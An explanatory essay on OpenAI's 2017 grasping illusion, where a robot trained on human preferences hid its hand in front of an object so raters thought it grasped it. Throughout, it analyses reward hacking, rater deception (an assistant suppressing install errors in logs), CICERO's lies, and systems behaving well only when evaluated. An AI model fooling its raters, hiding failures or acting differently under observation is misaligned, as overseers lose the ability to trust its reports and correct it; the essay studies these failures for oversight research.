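# The grasping illusion in OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human preferences

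## What OpenAI reported in 2017

In June 2017 OpenAI reported that a robot being trained to grasp an object had learned to appear to grasp it without taking hold of it. People watched videos of the robot and judged which behaviour looked better, and the robot learned from their judgments. It came to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on the video. Writers on AI safety now often cite this as an example of a system that satisfies its judges without doing the task.

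The training method used in the 2017 work is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rule it uses to choose its actions is called its policy. In RLHF, the reward is derived from the judgments that people, called raters, make about the system's behaviour.

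Before that, designers had mostly coded the reward themselves. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, explained the problem with this in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A short script can check whether a chess king is in checkmate, so a program can play millions of games and score every one. An assistant's job is harder to capture in code, since a good assistant arranges meetings but does not pass private information to the boss. A designer who tries to write all of that down will probably get something wrong, while short code will leave out most of the goal. Amodei's example was a boat-racing game that gives points for targets along the course. The boat could score best by circling in a small lagoon full of targets without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining high reward by exploiting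 a mismatch between the reward and what the designers want.

Demonstration is one way around the problem, but people can hardly demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and no human shape. They can still recognise good movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post by Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray that announced the new method on 13 June, uses a backflip as its example. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it by hand, a formula that multiplied backward rotation by small bonuses for height and a few other quantities. The simulated robot trained with this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than one that had learned from less than an hour of a rater's clicks.

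### How the method runs

Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the technical account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person could not score everything a system did, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So the researchers trained a second neural network to predict what the person would prefer, and used that network to supply the reward. They called it the reward predictor, but it is now usually called the reward model.

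The policy begins by acting at random. The software periodically takes two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them side by side to a rater, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell". The reward model learns to predict a higher total reward for the clips raters preferred. A tie counts half for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are left out of the data. The policy trains on the predicted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and clips of its new behaviour go to the rater. In practice, these steps run in parallel and repeat throughout training.

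Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, usually three, and showed raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although this hurt performance on some tasks. They also allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

The main experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each, and seven Atari video games, with 5,500 for each. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time, and they saw less than 1% of what the system did. On the robotics tasks, the results nearly matched those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Human feedback beat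 the ordinary method on the driving game Enduro, but Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the work, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because each result with human raters comes from a single run, whereas the comparison curves average three or five runs. An author did the rating for two of the robotics tasks because of a lack of time.

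Christiano and colleagues also taught the system behaviors for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons and some 70 hours of simulated practice. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and in Enduro the system learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from roughly 1,300. The researchers made all of these comparisons themselves. Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

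### The passage about the robot

OpenAI described the false grasp near the end of the post, under the heading "Challenges". It first warned that the method performs only as well as the rater's intuition about which behaviours look correct, so a rater who understands the task poorly may give less useful feedback. It added that in some domains the method can produce systems "adopting policies that trick the evaluators". Its one example was a robot that "was supposed to grasp items" but instead positioned its manipulator between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". A short animation follows the example. OpenAI "addressed this particular problem" by adding thick white lines as visual cues to help raters estimate depth easily.

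That is the entire primary record: two sentences about the robot and one animation.

The remedy indicates that the researchers thought viewers had trouble judging depth. A flat picture gives poor information about distance from the camera, and a hand in front of an object can cover the same part of the screen as a hand around it. Lines in the scene give viewers a reference for judging distance. This diagnosis is plausible, and the researchers had access to the footage and the training setup.

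OpenAI described the white lines as being "in the above animation", which is the one that illustrates the trick. It is unclear why footage of the false grasp would already include the lines meant to prevent it. Perhaps the researchers took a policy that had learned the trick without the lines and filmed it again with the lines added. Perhaps the clip dates from early in a new round of training, before the raters' better-informed choices had changed the behaviour. Or the lines may not have worked immediately or completely. Nothing in the post shows which explanation is correct, and there is no second animation of the robot holding the object properly.

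OpenAI also did not report the number of training runs, so the trick may have turned up once or many times. It did not say how many raters or comparisons there were, or whether the raters were contractors or the researchers themselves. A contractor with a two-sentence brief and an engineer who built the scene would probably not be equally easy to fool. The post mentions "the camera", which suggests a single view, but does not give its position or say whether it moved. It is also unclear whether the reward model used the same images as the raters or numerical readings of the robot's joints. The passage refers only to "a robot", but it is safe to infer that the robot was simulated, because every test in the post took place in simulated robotics or Atari games.

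The largest gap in the post concerns what the raters believed. The word "trick" implies that people chose clips of the false grasp because they thought it was real. That is the natural reading, but the post includes no votes and no account of what anyone thought they were seeing. A rater might also have chosen such a clip as the better of two failures, because the hand was at least near the object. The post also gives no figures for the remedy. "Addressed" could mean that the false grasp disappeared or that it became rarer, and we can't tell how much the lines helped without success rates from before and after they were added.

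### What the paper contains instead

The preprint has no grasping task, even in its appendices, although later writers often attribute the false grasp to the paper. The main text of the version that Christiano and colleagues presented at the NIPS machine learning conference that year has no such task either. The closest task is Reacher, in which a green dot on a robot arm should come as close as possible to a red dot, with nothing to pick up. The paper links to videos that, according to its text, show the backflip, the one-legged run, the Enduro driving and some very long rallies in Pong.

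The Pong rallies are the paper's own example of training gone wrong, but they had a different cause from the grasping illusion. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the judgments at the start of training rather than throughout. The reward model then had no feedback on the situations that the policy reached later, and it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the ball went back and forth indefinitely. In these tests a program stood in for the rater and answered according to the true score, so the judgments were correct but didn't cover the later situations. Leike and colleagues used the same Pong behaviour to illustrate reward hacking in DeepMind's post, published a day before OpenAI's, and did not mention the robot hand.

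Other material from the time adds no detail about the grasp. The Register quoted the post's warning about the rater's intuition but left out the robot, which the post describes immediately afterward. When Amodei discussed the method with Wiblin a few weeks after the paper appeared, he included "you don't want AI systems tricking you" in a quick list of unsolved problems, without elaborating. OpenAI also released code for the method, with a reward model, an example system and a web page for collecting judgments, but its announcement, *Gathering human feedback*, doesn't mention a grasping task.

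The standard versions of the robotics tasks subtract reward for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties, reasoning that a human supervisor can't see torques directly, so the original rewards matched human preferences poorly. This was reasonable for their purpose of finding out whether human judgments could replace a written reward. But it meant the experiments didn't test something that designers may well care about and raters cannot see. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about cases like the grasp, where what mattered was hard to see on the screen.

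The instructions told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, they were to ignore how the system had got into its situation. Such rules keep judgments consistent across raters, but they also tie the reward to how things look over a second or two. In the Pendulum task, the pole could swing off the side of the screen. The instructions warned of many "can't tell" answers and said that a pole in sight and still up was better than one out of sight. That rule works when the rater notices that something is missing, but nothing appears to be missing when a hand seems to be holding an object.

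In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The system never learned to beat the first level with human raters. With the program that answered from the true score, it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, though more slowly. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and difficult to evaluate. They had already asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before rating it, because a short clip often gives little idea of what a game is about. Their explanation is a guess. There was only one run with human raters, so the failure could have had other causes, such as contractors disagreeing with one another or working at uneven rates. If the guess is right, the raters mostly could not tell what was happening in the clips, so the policy had little to learn from.

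## Why training on human judgments can reward a false grasp

### What one camera shows

A simple calculation shows how depth disappears from a camera image. Suppose a camera sits at the origin and looks along the z-axis, with distances in centimetres. A point at (x, y, z) then appears on the image at a position proportional to (x/z, y/z). An object at (10, 0, 100) appears 10/100 = 0.1 to the right of the centre, and a hand at (8, 0, 80) appears at 8/80 = 0.1. They fall on the same image point although they are about 20 cm apart. (The coordinates are illustrative, since OpenAI published none.)

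A second camera at the side, at (−100, 0, 90) and looking along the x-axis, shows the object and the hand clearly apart. In its image, the object is 10/110, or about 0.09, to one side of the centre, and the hand is 10/108, or about 0.09, to the other.

The front view does contain some clues. The hand looks a quarter larger at 80 cm from the camera than it would at 100 cm, and fingers that close around an object partly disappear behind it. But a rater who spends a few seconds on a pair of short clips could easily miss these clues.

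The false grasp is probably also easier to learn. The hand can cover the object on the screen from anywhere on the line between the camera and the object, but to grasp the object, it has to reach it and close around it, and the object may slip or roll away.

### From choices to rewards

Christiano and colleagues converted choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things by comparing them in pairs. If the reward model predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for two clips, the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

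$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Solving for the difference gives

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

In a hypothetical example, raters prefer a false grasp to a plain miss 90% of the time, so the gap in learned reward is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Raters also prefer a real grasp to a miss 90% of the time, but they cannot tell a real grasp from a false one, so they choose each half the time. The gap between the two grasps is therefore ln 1, or zero. If a miss scores 0, both kinds of grasp score about 2.2.

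The reward therefore does not favor the real grasp over the false one, and training tends to settle on whichever is easier. Suppose the robot can put its hand in front of the object every time, while its attempts at a real grasp succeed 70% of the time and otherwise end in a visible miss. The false grasp then earns 2.2 on average and the real attempt earns 0.7 × 2.2, or about 1.5, even though raters never preferred a false grasp to a successful real one.

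The problem would remain even if the reward model had better information than the raters, such as the exact position of every joint. It would still be trained to reproduce the raters' answers, which are the same for a real grasp and a false one.

Now suppose that a depth cue, such as lines in the scene, exposes 80% of false grasps. Raters choose the real grasp in those comparisons and in half of the rest, or 90% overall. The gap between a real and a false grasp is again 2.2, but now in favour of the real one. The false grasp drops to roughly the level of a miss, and a real attempt worth 1.5 beats it, so a cue can work even if it misses some false grasps.

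This result depends on which false grasps escape notice. If that is a matter of chance, the policy cannot affect it. But the lines might fail only when the hand is in certain positions, such as where it hides them. A reward model could learn to recognise those positions, since raters approve of them more often, and the policy could then move to them. The gap between a real and a false grasp would still be zero there.

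### Why the safeguards miss the error

The 2017 method included several protections against bad judgments and bad reward models. They work against gaps in the data or random errors, which go in either direction and tend to cancel out. But a camera that hides depth causes systematic error, because raters make the same mistake each time.

Collecting more comparisons, the simplest protection, gives a more precise estimate of how often raters choose the false grasp from this camera angle, but it can't show how often they would choose it if they could see the depth. If they choose it over a miss 90% of the time from this angle, an estimate of that rate from 100 comparisons will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by about 0.3.

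The allowance for 10% random answers assumes that people have a constant chance of error, however obvious the better clip is. It makes the illustrative case slightly worse. If 5% of all answers favour the false grasp by chance, the other 85 points must come from the 90% of answers that are considered. The odds among those are 17 to 1, so the learned gap over a miss rises from 2.2 to ln 17, or about 2.8. If answers are evenly split between real and false grasps, the learned gap between them is still zero.

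Querying raters where the reward models disagree does not expose the error either, because each model trained on a random resample of the same judgments. If raters consistently approve of false grasps, the models will agree about them, so the software is less likely to show those clips again. Showing them again would not help anyway, because the rater would make the same mistake. The researchers also held back about 37% of the judgments for each model to check that it had not memorised its training data, but those judgments contain the same error.

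Collecting feedback throughout training protects against a different failure, the endless rallies in Pong. The judgments there were correct but did not cover what the policy did later. New judgments would have corrected the reward model, since anyone can see that winning a point is better than rallying endlessly. With the false grasp, raters do see new clips but approve of them, so more feedback reinforces the behavior. To correct it, raters need a better view of the grasp.

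A rater who sees a convincing grasp has no reason to click the "can't tell" button. If a suspicious rater does click it, the software drops the comparison, so the click does not count against the false grasp. The reward model then estimates the false grasp's reward from similar clips, and the most similar clips show real grasps.

### A theory of what raters cannot see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in general when raters see only part of what matters (partial observability). They mention the 2017 robot hand as an earlier case of raters misreading what they saw.

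In their model, the policy sees the full state of the world at each step, while the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a camera image or a log file. A sequence of states s has a true value G(s), which is the total reward that the rater would assign with full knowledge. After seeing the observations o, the rater has a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence of states that might have produced them. The rater judges the clip by its expected value under that belief:

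$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these expected values in place of the true ones. Standard RLHF treats the rater's estimate as the true value. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, it therefore finds the policy that maximises the rater's average estimate. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs, and the true average J.

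Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a false one 0, and the rater thinks there is a 70% chance that the hand on the screen is really holding the object. Both kinds of grasp produce the same image, so both get an estimated value of 0.7. A rater who knew that this robot always fakes its grasps would instead value the same image at 0. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the rater knows exactly which policy is acting and reasons perfectly about its effects, a case they call unrealistic.

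A rater can be wrong by overestimating a sequence or by underestimating it, and Lang and colleagues define a failure for each. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the policy by more on average, and the policy looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the policy by less on average, but the policy is truly worse.

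Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave examples from his childhood chores in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping debris under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents look up from the television and see him working is overjustification. This route gives them accurate information, but it takes longer and disturbs them.

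The main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because the gap J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap grows. That can happen only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls.

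The theorem assumes that observations have no randomness and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not choose this way, but regard the assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model.

The theorem does not apply if a real and a false grasp look equally good and the robot can do both reliably, because the real grasp then also looks best. Training might still end in a false grasp, but only because human judgments don't favor either one. The theorem does apply when real attempts sometimes visibly fail, as in the example with a 70% success rate. The false grasp then looks strictly better and counts as deceptive inflation.

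### A worked example

In Lang and colleagues' example, a software assistant has installed graphics drivers and may now try to install CUDA, a package that requires them. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

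If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure totals −4, so this rater prefers the log with the hidden failure, even though hiding the failure is worse. The table gives the average value of each policy for this rater when the installation succeeds half the time, and for a more suspicious rater when it rarely succeeds.

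| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Value to a rater who suspects hiding at 50% | True value, 10% success | Value to a rater who suspects hiding at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects a policy that hides errors. The policy looks to the rater as if it is worth 4.5, but it is worth only 3, less than the 3.5 that honest logging would have been worth. This is deceptive inflation, and it stops once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6.

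A suspicious rater can also reward the wrong behavior. In the second case, the assistant should stop, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping produces the silent log that the rater distrusts, so RLHF selects a policy that attempts the installation in plain view even though it will probably fail, which is called overjustification. Similarly, a robot with a distrustful rater might keep turning a properly held object towards the camera when it should be moving on to the next task.

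Lang and colleagues checked the calculation by training small reward models on a simulated rater's answers. The behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real raters hold such beliefs.

### Does this count as deception?

Emmons told Filan that the theory's definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the system. A system meets it by finding, through trial and error, a behaviour that gives people false beliefs and earns it more approval. The false grasp fits this definition without any evidence that the robot had a model of the rater's mind, although the word "trick" in OpenAI's post suggests that the robot understood its audience.

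Filan pointed out to Emmons that whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how badly the human reasons, so a robot that innocently opens a refrigerator could deceive someone who takes this as proof that the whole house is clean. Emmons replied that the definition fits best when applied to the results of training, because training would favour opening the refrigerator only if doing so won approval. Filan also noted that a policy could count as deceptive merely because the truly best policy happens to tell people more. Emmons and his co-authors had considered letting users choose another policy for comparison, but they worried that a poor choice would distort the definition. Emmons believed, without having checked, that the theorem would also fail in that case.

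### When knowing the rater's view helps

If the problem comes from treating the rater's estimate as the truth, one remedy is to model the rater's beliefs. A designer who knows what the rater saw and believed can ask which true values would have produced the rater's answers.

Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works. In another example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python package, and a successful installation leaves the log empty. Under standard RLHF, the assistant skips the installation when the rater is trusting, getting credit for a silent success, and produces a long, unwanted report when the rater is suspicious. When the researchers built the rater's beliefs into the training, the assistant installed the package quietly in both cases, as it should. The silent log is ambiguous, but its parts also appear in other sequences that the rater can read clearly, and comparisons involving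 those sequences determine the missing values.

The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's answers depend only on the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Raising the value of one and lowering the other enough to keep this average the same leaves every answer unchanged. So some reward functions that fit the answers perfectly favour suppressing errors, and no amount of data can rule them out.

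Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the rater's answers leave undetermined about the true values. It consists of every change to those values that can come from changing the rewards of individual states and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. If only a change of zero meets both conditions, the answers determine the true values up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Modelling the rater's view led to the best policy in three of their four test cases, but in one of those three the ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

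The same analysis applies to the robot. If raters only ever see the hand covering the object, their answers determine only an average value for real and false grasps, and even knowing exactly what the raters believe would not reveal the value of each. Clips in which real and false grasps have visibly different outcomes could reveal it. For example, a hand that is merely in front of an object cannot lift it, so raters could reward the real grasp through its result if clips continued until the robot lifted something.

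Even where recovery is possible in principle, someone has to specify the beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in specifying them cause only small errors in the recovered values, if there is no ambiguity. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states in a complex environment.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these sequences with a short list of features the rater cares about. In their robot hand example, if a rater approves of a clip and the designer knows the rater believed the ball was grasped, the approval should count in favour of grasping rather than putting a hand in front of the ball.

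They also give an example in which a rater misses a security flaw in a piece of code. The rater sees no flaw in the other samples either, so the designer cannot learn from the feedback how much flaws matter, and the learned reward could even favour them. Adding one sample with a flaw that the rater notices solves the problem. The designer can then work out the value of a flaw by comparing that sample's score with the score of an otherwise similar sample that the rater believes is clean. The rater can still misread the original sample, as long as the designer knows what the rater believed about it. For the robot, this suggests that raters need to catch only some of the false grasps. The designer would still have to know which ones they missed, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for using large AI models to estimate such beliefs.

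Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They restate the earlier result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as its true value falls short. In the CUDA example, the rater overrates hiding errors by 1.5 points, while hiding them lowers true value by only 0.5. They propose adding a monitor with access to everything the system did and a verifier that checks the monitor's accusations, with a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from deception. For the robot, a second camera could serve as the monitor.

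Even if people could see the whole scene, they could still make mistakes about the future. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from cases in which people mispredict how an AI system's advice will turn out for them after the conversation ends. The false grasp involves no such prediction, because the hand is already empty when the rater approves the clip.

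## How the case is used in arguments about rewards and human feedback

The simplest argument that draws on the false grasp is that reward hacking can persist even when the reward is learned from people to avoid the gaps in hand-written formulas. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) used the robot hand to show this.

In one of the roughly 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had collected, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking anything. A longer reward formula could also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but designers easily miss such conditions. Krakovna and colleagues present human feedback as an alternative to covering every case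 in a formula, then give the false grasp as an example of how that feedback can be inaccurate.

If raters approved because they thought the robot was holding the object, this one example is enough to show that a reward learned from people can go wrong in the same general way as a hand-written one, though not how often this happens.

Krakovna and colleagues add that further feedback can correct a system's attempts to exploit an inaccurate reward model. That would work for the endless Pong rallies, but not for the false grasp if the raters kept watching from the same camera angle.

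They also argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small error that a poorer one would miss. The false grasp is weak evidence for this, because it is a crude trick that a poor learner would probably find before it learned to grasp. A more capable robot might even have less to gain from the trick, since fewer of its real attempts would visibly fail.

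### Would anyone watching have noticed?

In many well-known examples of reward hacking, a program calculated the reward, and a person watching could have seen that something was wrong. The boat that circled a lagoon for points also caught fire and crashed into other boats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers, and several are of this kind. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents let damaged enemies recover their shields, then damaged them again for more reward. In Pokémon Red, an agent stayed near some animated water and flowers because it earned reward for new images on the screen.

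In the grasping task, the reward came from OpenAI's raters, who were watching the robot. The task therefore already had what would be a sensible remedy for the boat, which is to have someone watch. Dharna and colleagues also connect the two cases, describing human judgment as the natural response to the failures in games and then treating the robot hand as a test of that response.

Their collection also includes a fault in CycleGAN, an image program that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Part of its training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the original photograph, and it learned to store details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice. A patch of map that looked plain grey could contain the information needed to restore black dots on a white roof. People could not have found the fault by looking at the map, but their opinions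 of the map did not affect the training, whereas with the robot hand the viewers' mistake became part of the reward.

The false grasp is more relevant to human oversight than most examples of reward hacking because it fooled the people judging the system. For the same reason, other examples cannot make up for how little is documented about this one. Cases like the boat race and the Lego blocks show that written rewards often fail, but they provide little evidence of how often systems fool human judges.

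### From a blind spot to selective misbehaviour

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the false grasp as an early step in an argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They present it as reward hacking in a simple environment and pair it with language models that produced text their reward models scored highly but human raters judged bad. Only the robot example involves a mistake by the people themselves, since people could still recognise the bad text.

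Ngo and colleagues then consider situational awareness, a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as how its supervisors will react to what it does. They argue that a policy with enough of it could behave well most of the time and exploit errors in the reward only where it predicted that no one would notice. It might repeat a supervisor's stated views whether or not they were true, or tell only lies that existing tools for inspecting neural networks could not catch. Penalties might not help much, because a policy that loses reward whenever raters catch it also learns what they fail to catch. Supervisors may then be unable to tell whether it has improved or become better at avoiding detection.

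The false grasp supports the starting point of this argument, since a policy apparently gained approval through something its raters could not see. It does not support the part about selection, because OpenAI did not report that the robot behaved differently when raters had a better view, or that it could tell one view from another. Trial and error in front of one camera is enough to explain the false grasp.

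Ngo and colleagues take their evidence for the later steps from other systems. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. This is evidence that the model had relevant knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge against raters. Some digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve in a computer, are a closer example of selective behaviour. They evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. This suggests that selective behaviour may not require much understanding, as long as the system can detect some difference between the test and other situations. The grasping robot had no known signal of this kind.

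Christiano, who worked on the original method, discussed the case with Barnes and other colleagues in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in late 2019. They describe it as behaviour in a 3D simulator that looked right in a 2D clip. They then imagine paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This would encourage lazy and incorrect answers, and they expect the same problem if people reward an AI system that knows far more physics than they do.

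The robot's raters needed a better view of the scene, which they would have understood immediately. The layperson can read the whole answer but lacks the knowledge to judge it, so there is no obvious equivalent to adding a second camera. Barnes and colleagues were studying debate as a possible substitute, with two experts defending different answers and a less expert judge choosing between them. They tested it with people on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Early debates did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. One reason was that the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from weak parts of the argument. These trials are better evidence than the robot hand about tasks that exceed a judge's knowledge, although they involved human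 debaters and no trained system.

### Was it only a bug?

OpenAI easily fixed the false grasp by adding white lines, so one might conclude that it was an ordinary bug. If most faults in human feedback are like this, careful engineering can deal with them.

But someone had to notice the fault first, and OpenAI did not explain how. A simulation makes this fairly easy, because the software has to track the hand and the object, and a researcher can usually view the scene from another angle. So the people who checked the result could know more than the people who rated it. Checkers may not have that advantage when a system writes a long report, predicts the distant future or produces code with a possible security flaw. Even if someone suspects an error in such work, no simple visual cue will reveal it.

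John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that RLHF removes the warnings engineers need. Engineers usually make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers may fix some errors, but they also have a reason to make the software fail silently. Similarly, he argues, RLHF selects for behaviour whose problems people consistently overlook. The robot hand is his example of this happening even in a system with little ability.

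The grasping illusion is a good example of that narrower point. But the process Wentworth expects to fail worked in this case, since OpenAI saw the problem and changed the scene. A commenter on the essay objected that techniques like RLHF partly fix problems and partly hide them, so they could still help overall. Wentworth replied that companies would fix the visible problems anyway, so alignment researchers gain little by working on RLHF. The robot hand example cannot settle this disagreement about how researchers should spend their time.

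We know about the grasping illusion only because someone noticed it, which limits what we can learn from it. False successes that nobody detects don't appear in lists of examples, so these lists overstate how often people catch such errors. They do not show, however, that many others remain hidden. To estimate how many do, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the raters do not, as in some later experiments with language models.

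### The dispute over the word "deception"

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies the false grasp as deception, which it defines as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The survey also covers CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would help defend against such an invasion, and then reported to Germany that they were ready to attack. The robot hand involved no comparable plan. The paper says that its deception emerged "without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator" and attributes it to the structure of the training.

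One objection to calling the robot's behavior deceptive is that a deceiver must intend others to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A robot that learned which movements raise its reward need not intend anything about anyone's beliefs. On this view, the raters made a mistake and training reinforced the movements that caused it, but nobody deceived them.

Park and colleagues answer that their definition does not require intentions. It depends on whether the false beliefs are a coincidence or regularly help to bring about an outcome that the system's training promotes. They think the relevant question for reducing risk is whether we would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

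Park and colleagues also argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Some functionalists think that if beliefs and goals explain a system's behavior well, that is evidence the system has them. Others also require internal representations with particular features, and Park and colleagues leave open whether AI systems have these.

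The appeal to functionalism is most persuasive for systems such as CICERO, whose varied messages are hard to explain without mentioning a goal. It gives little support for the robot hand, because the reward already explains why training favoured the hand's position, and attributing a belief about the rater to the robot would add nothing. The classification therefore depends on the behavioural definition.

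The false grasp meets that definition if the raters believed the robot was holding the object, which is somewhat uncertain because the votes are missing.

The comparison with a human is less convincing because it relies on intention, which the definition was supposed to leave out. If a child held a hand in front of a ball to get credit for catching it, we would call this deceptive because we would assume the child knew the ball had not been caught.

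The difference also affects how well safeguards work. If the researchers moved the camera after training, a system that understood what the rater could see might move its hand to block the new view. A policy that had only learned which positions earn reward would presumably leave its hand where it was, and the rater would see the gap between the hand and the object. OpenAI reported no such test. The original raters would have been equally wrong in both cases, which is a good reason to have a behavioural term, but a surprise inspection protects much better against the unaware policy. Similarly, Park and colleagues recommend research on "AI lie detectors", which compare what a system tells people with its internal representation of the truth, but the robot might have no internal representation of whether it had succeeded.

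So "deception" is a defensible description of the false grasp's effect on raters. But the false grasp is not evidence that a system planned to mislead anyone, and Park and colleagues do not use it that way.

### How retellings changed the record

Writers have credited the case to different sources and described it in different ways.

| Account | Source credited | Description of the case |
|---|---|---|
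| Krakovna and colleagues | The 2017 paper | The agent fooled the evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object |
| Barnes and colleagues | "An OpenAI paper" | Incorrect 3D behaviour looked right in a 2D clip |
| Ngo and colleagues | The 2017 post | A claw only seemed to grasp a ball, and supervisors mistakenly gave it high reward |
| Park and colleagues | The 2017 paper | Reviewers approved, although the hand had never touched the ball |
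| Dharna and colleagues | Both the post and the paper, but only the post in the list of sources | People saw the robot from a single perspective and judged whether it was holding the object |

Some additions are harmless. OpenAI wrote about "items" and a "manipulator", but the animation shows a simulated hand near a yellow ball on a platform, with a red ball floating above it. The single perspective is also a reasonable inference.

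The claim that the hand never touched the ball goes further than what OpenAI wrote, which was only that the robot appeared to be grasping the object when it was not. The hand could have brushed or pushed the ball without grasping it. This doesn't affect the argument about human feedback, but a reader could easily mistake the detail for something the researchers observed.

Dharna and colleagues make a more important change by describing raters who judge whether the robot is holding an object. The 2017 raters only had to choose between two clips, which they could do without forming a belief about the grasp. The retelling therefore removes the main doubt about whether anyone was deceived.

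Crediting the case to the paper creates a different problem, because it suggests that the case has the documentation of a published experiment. DeepMind's post may have helped spread this error. Park and colleagues took their picture of the hand from that post, which they call a "second-hand source", and they too credited the paper.

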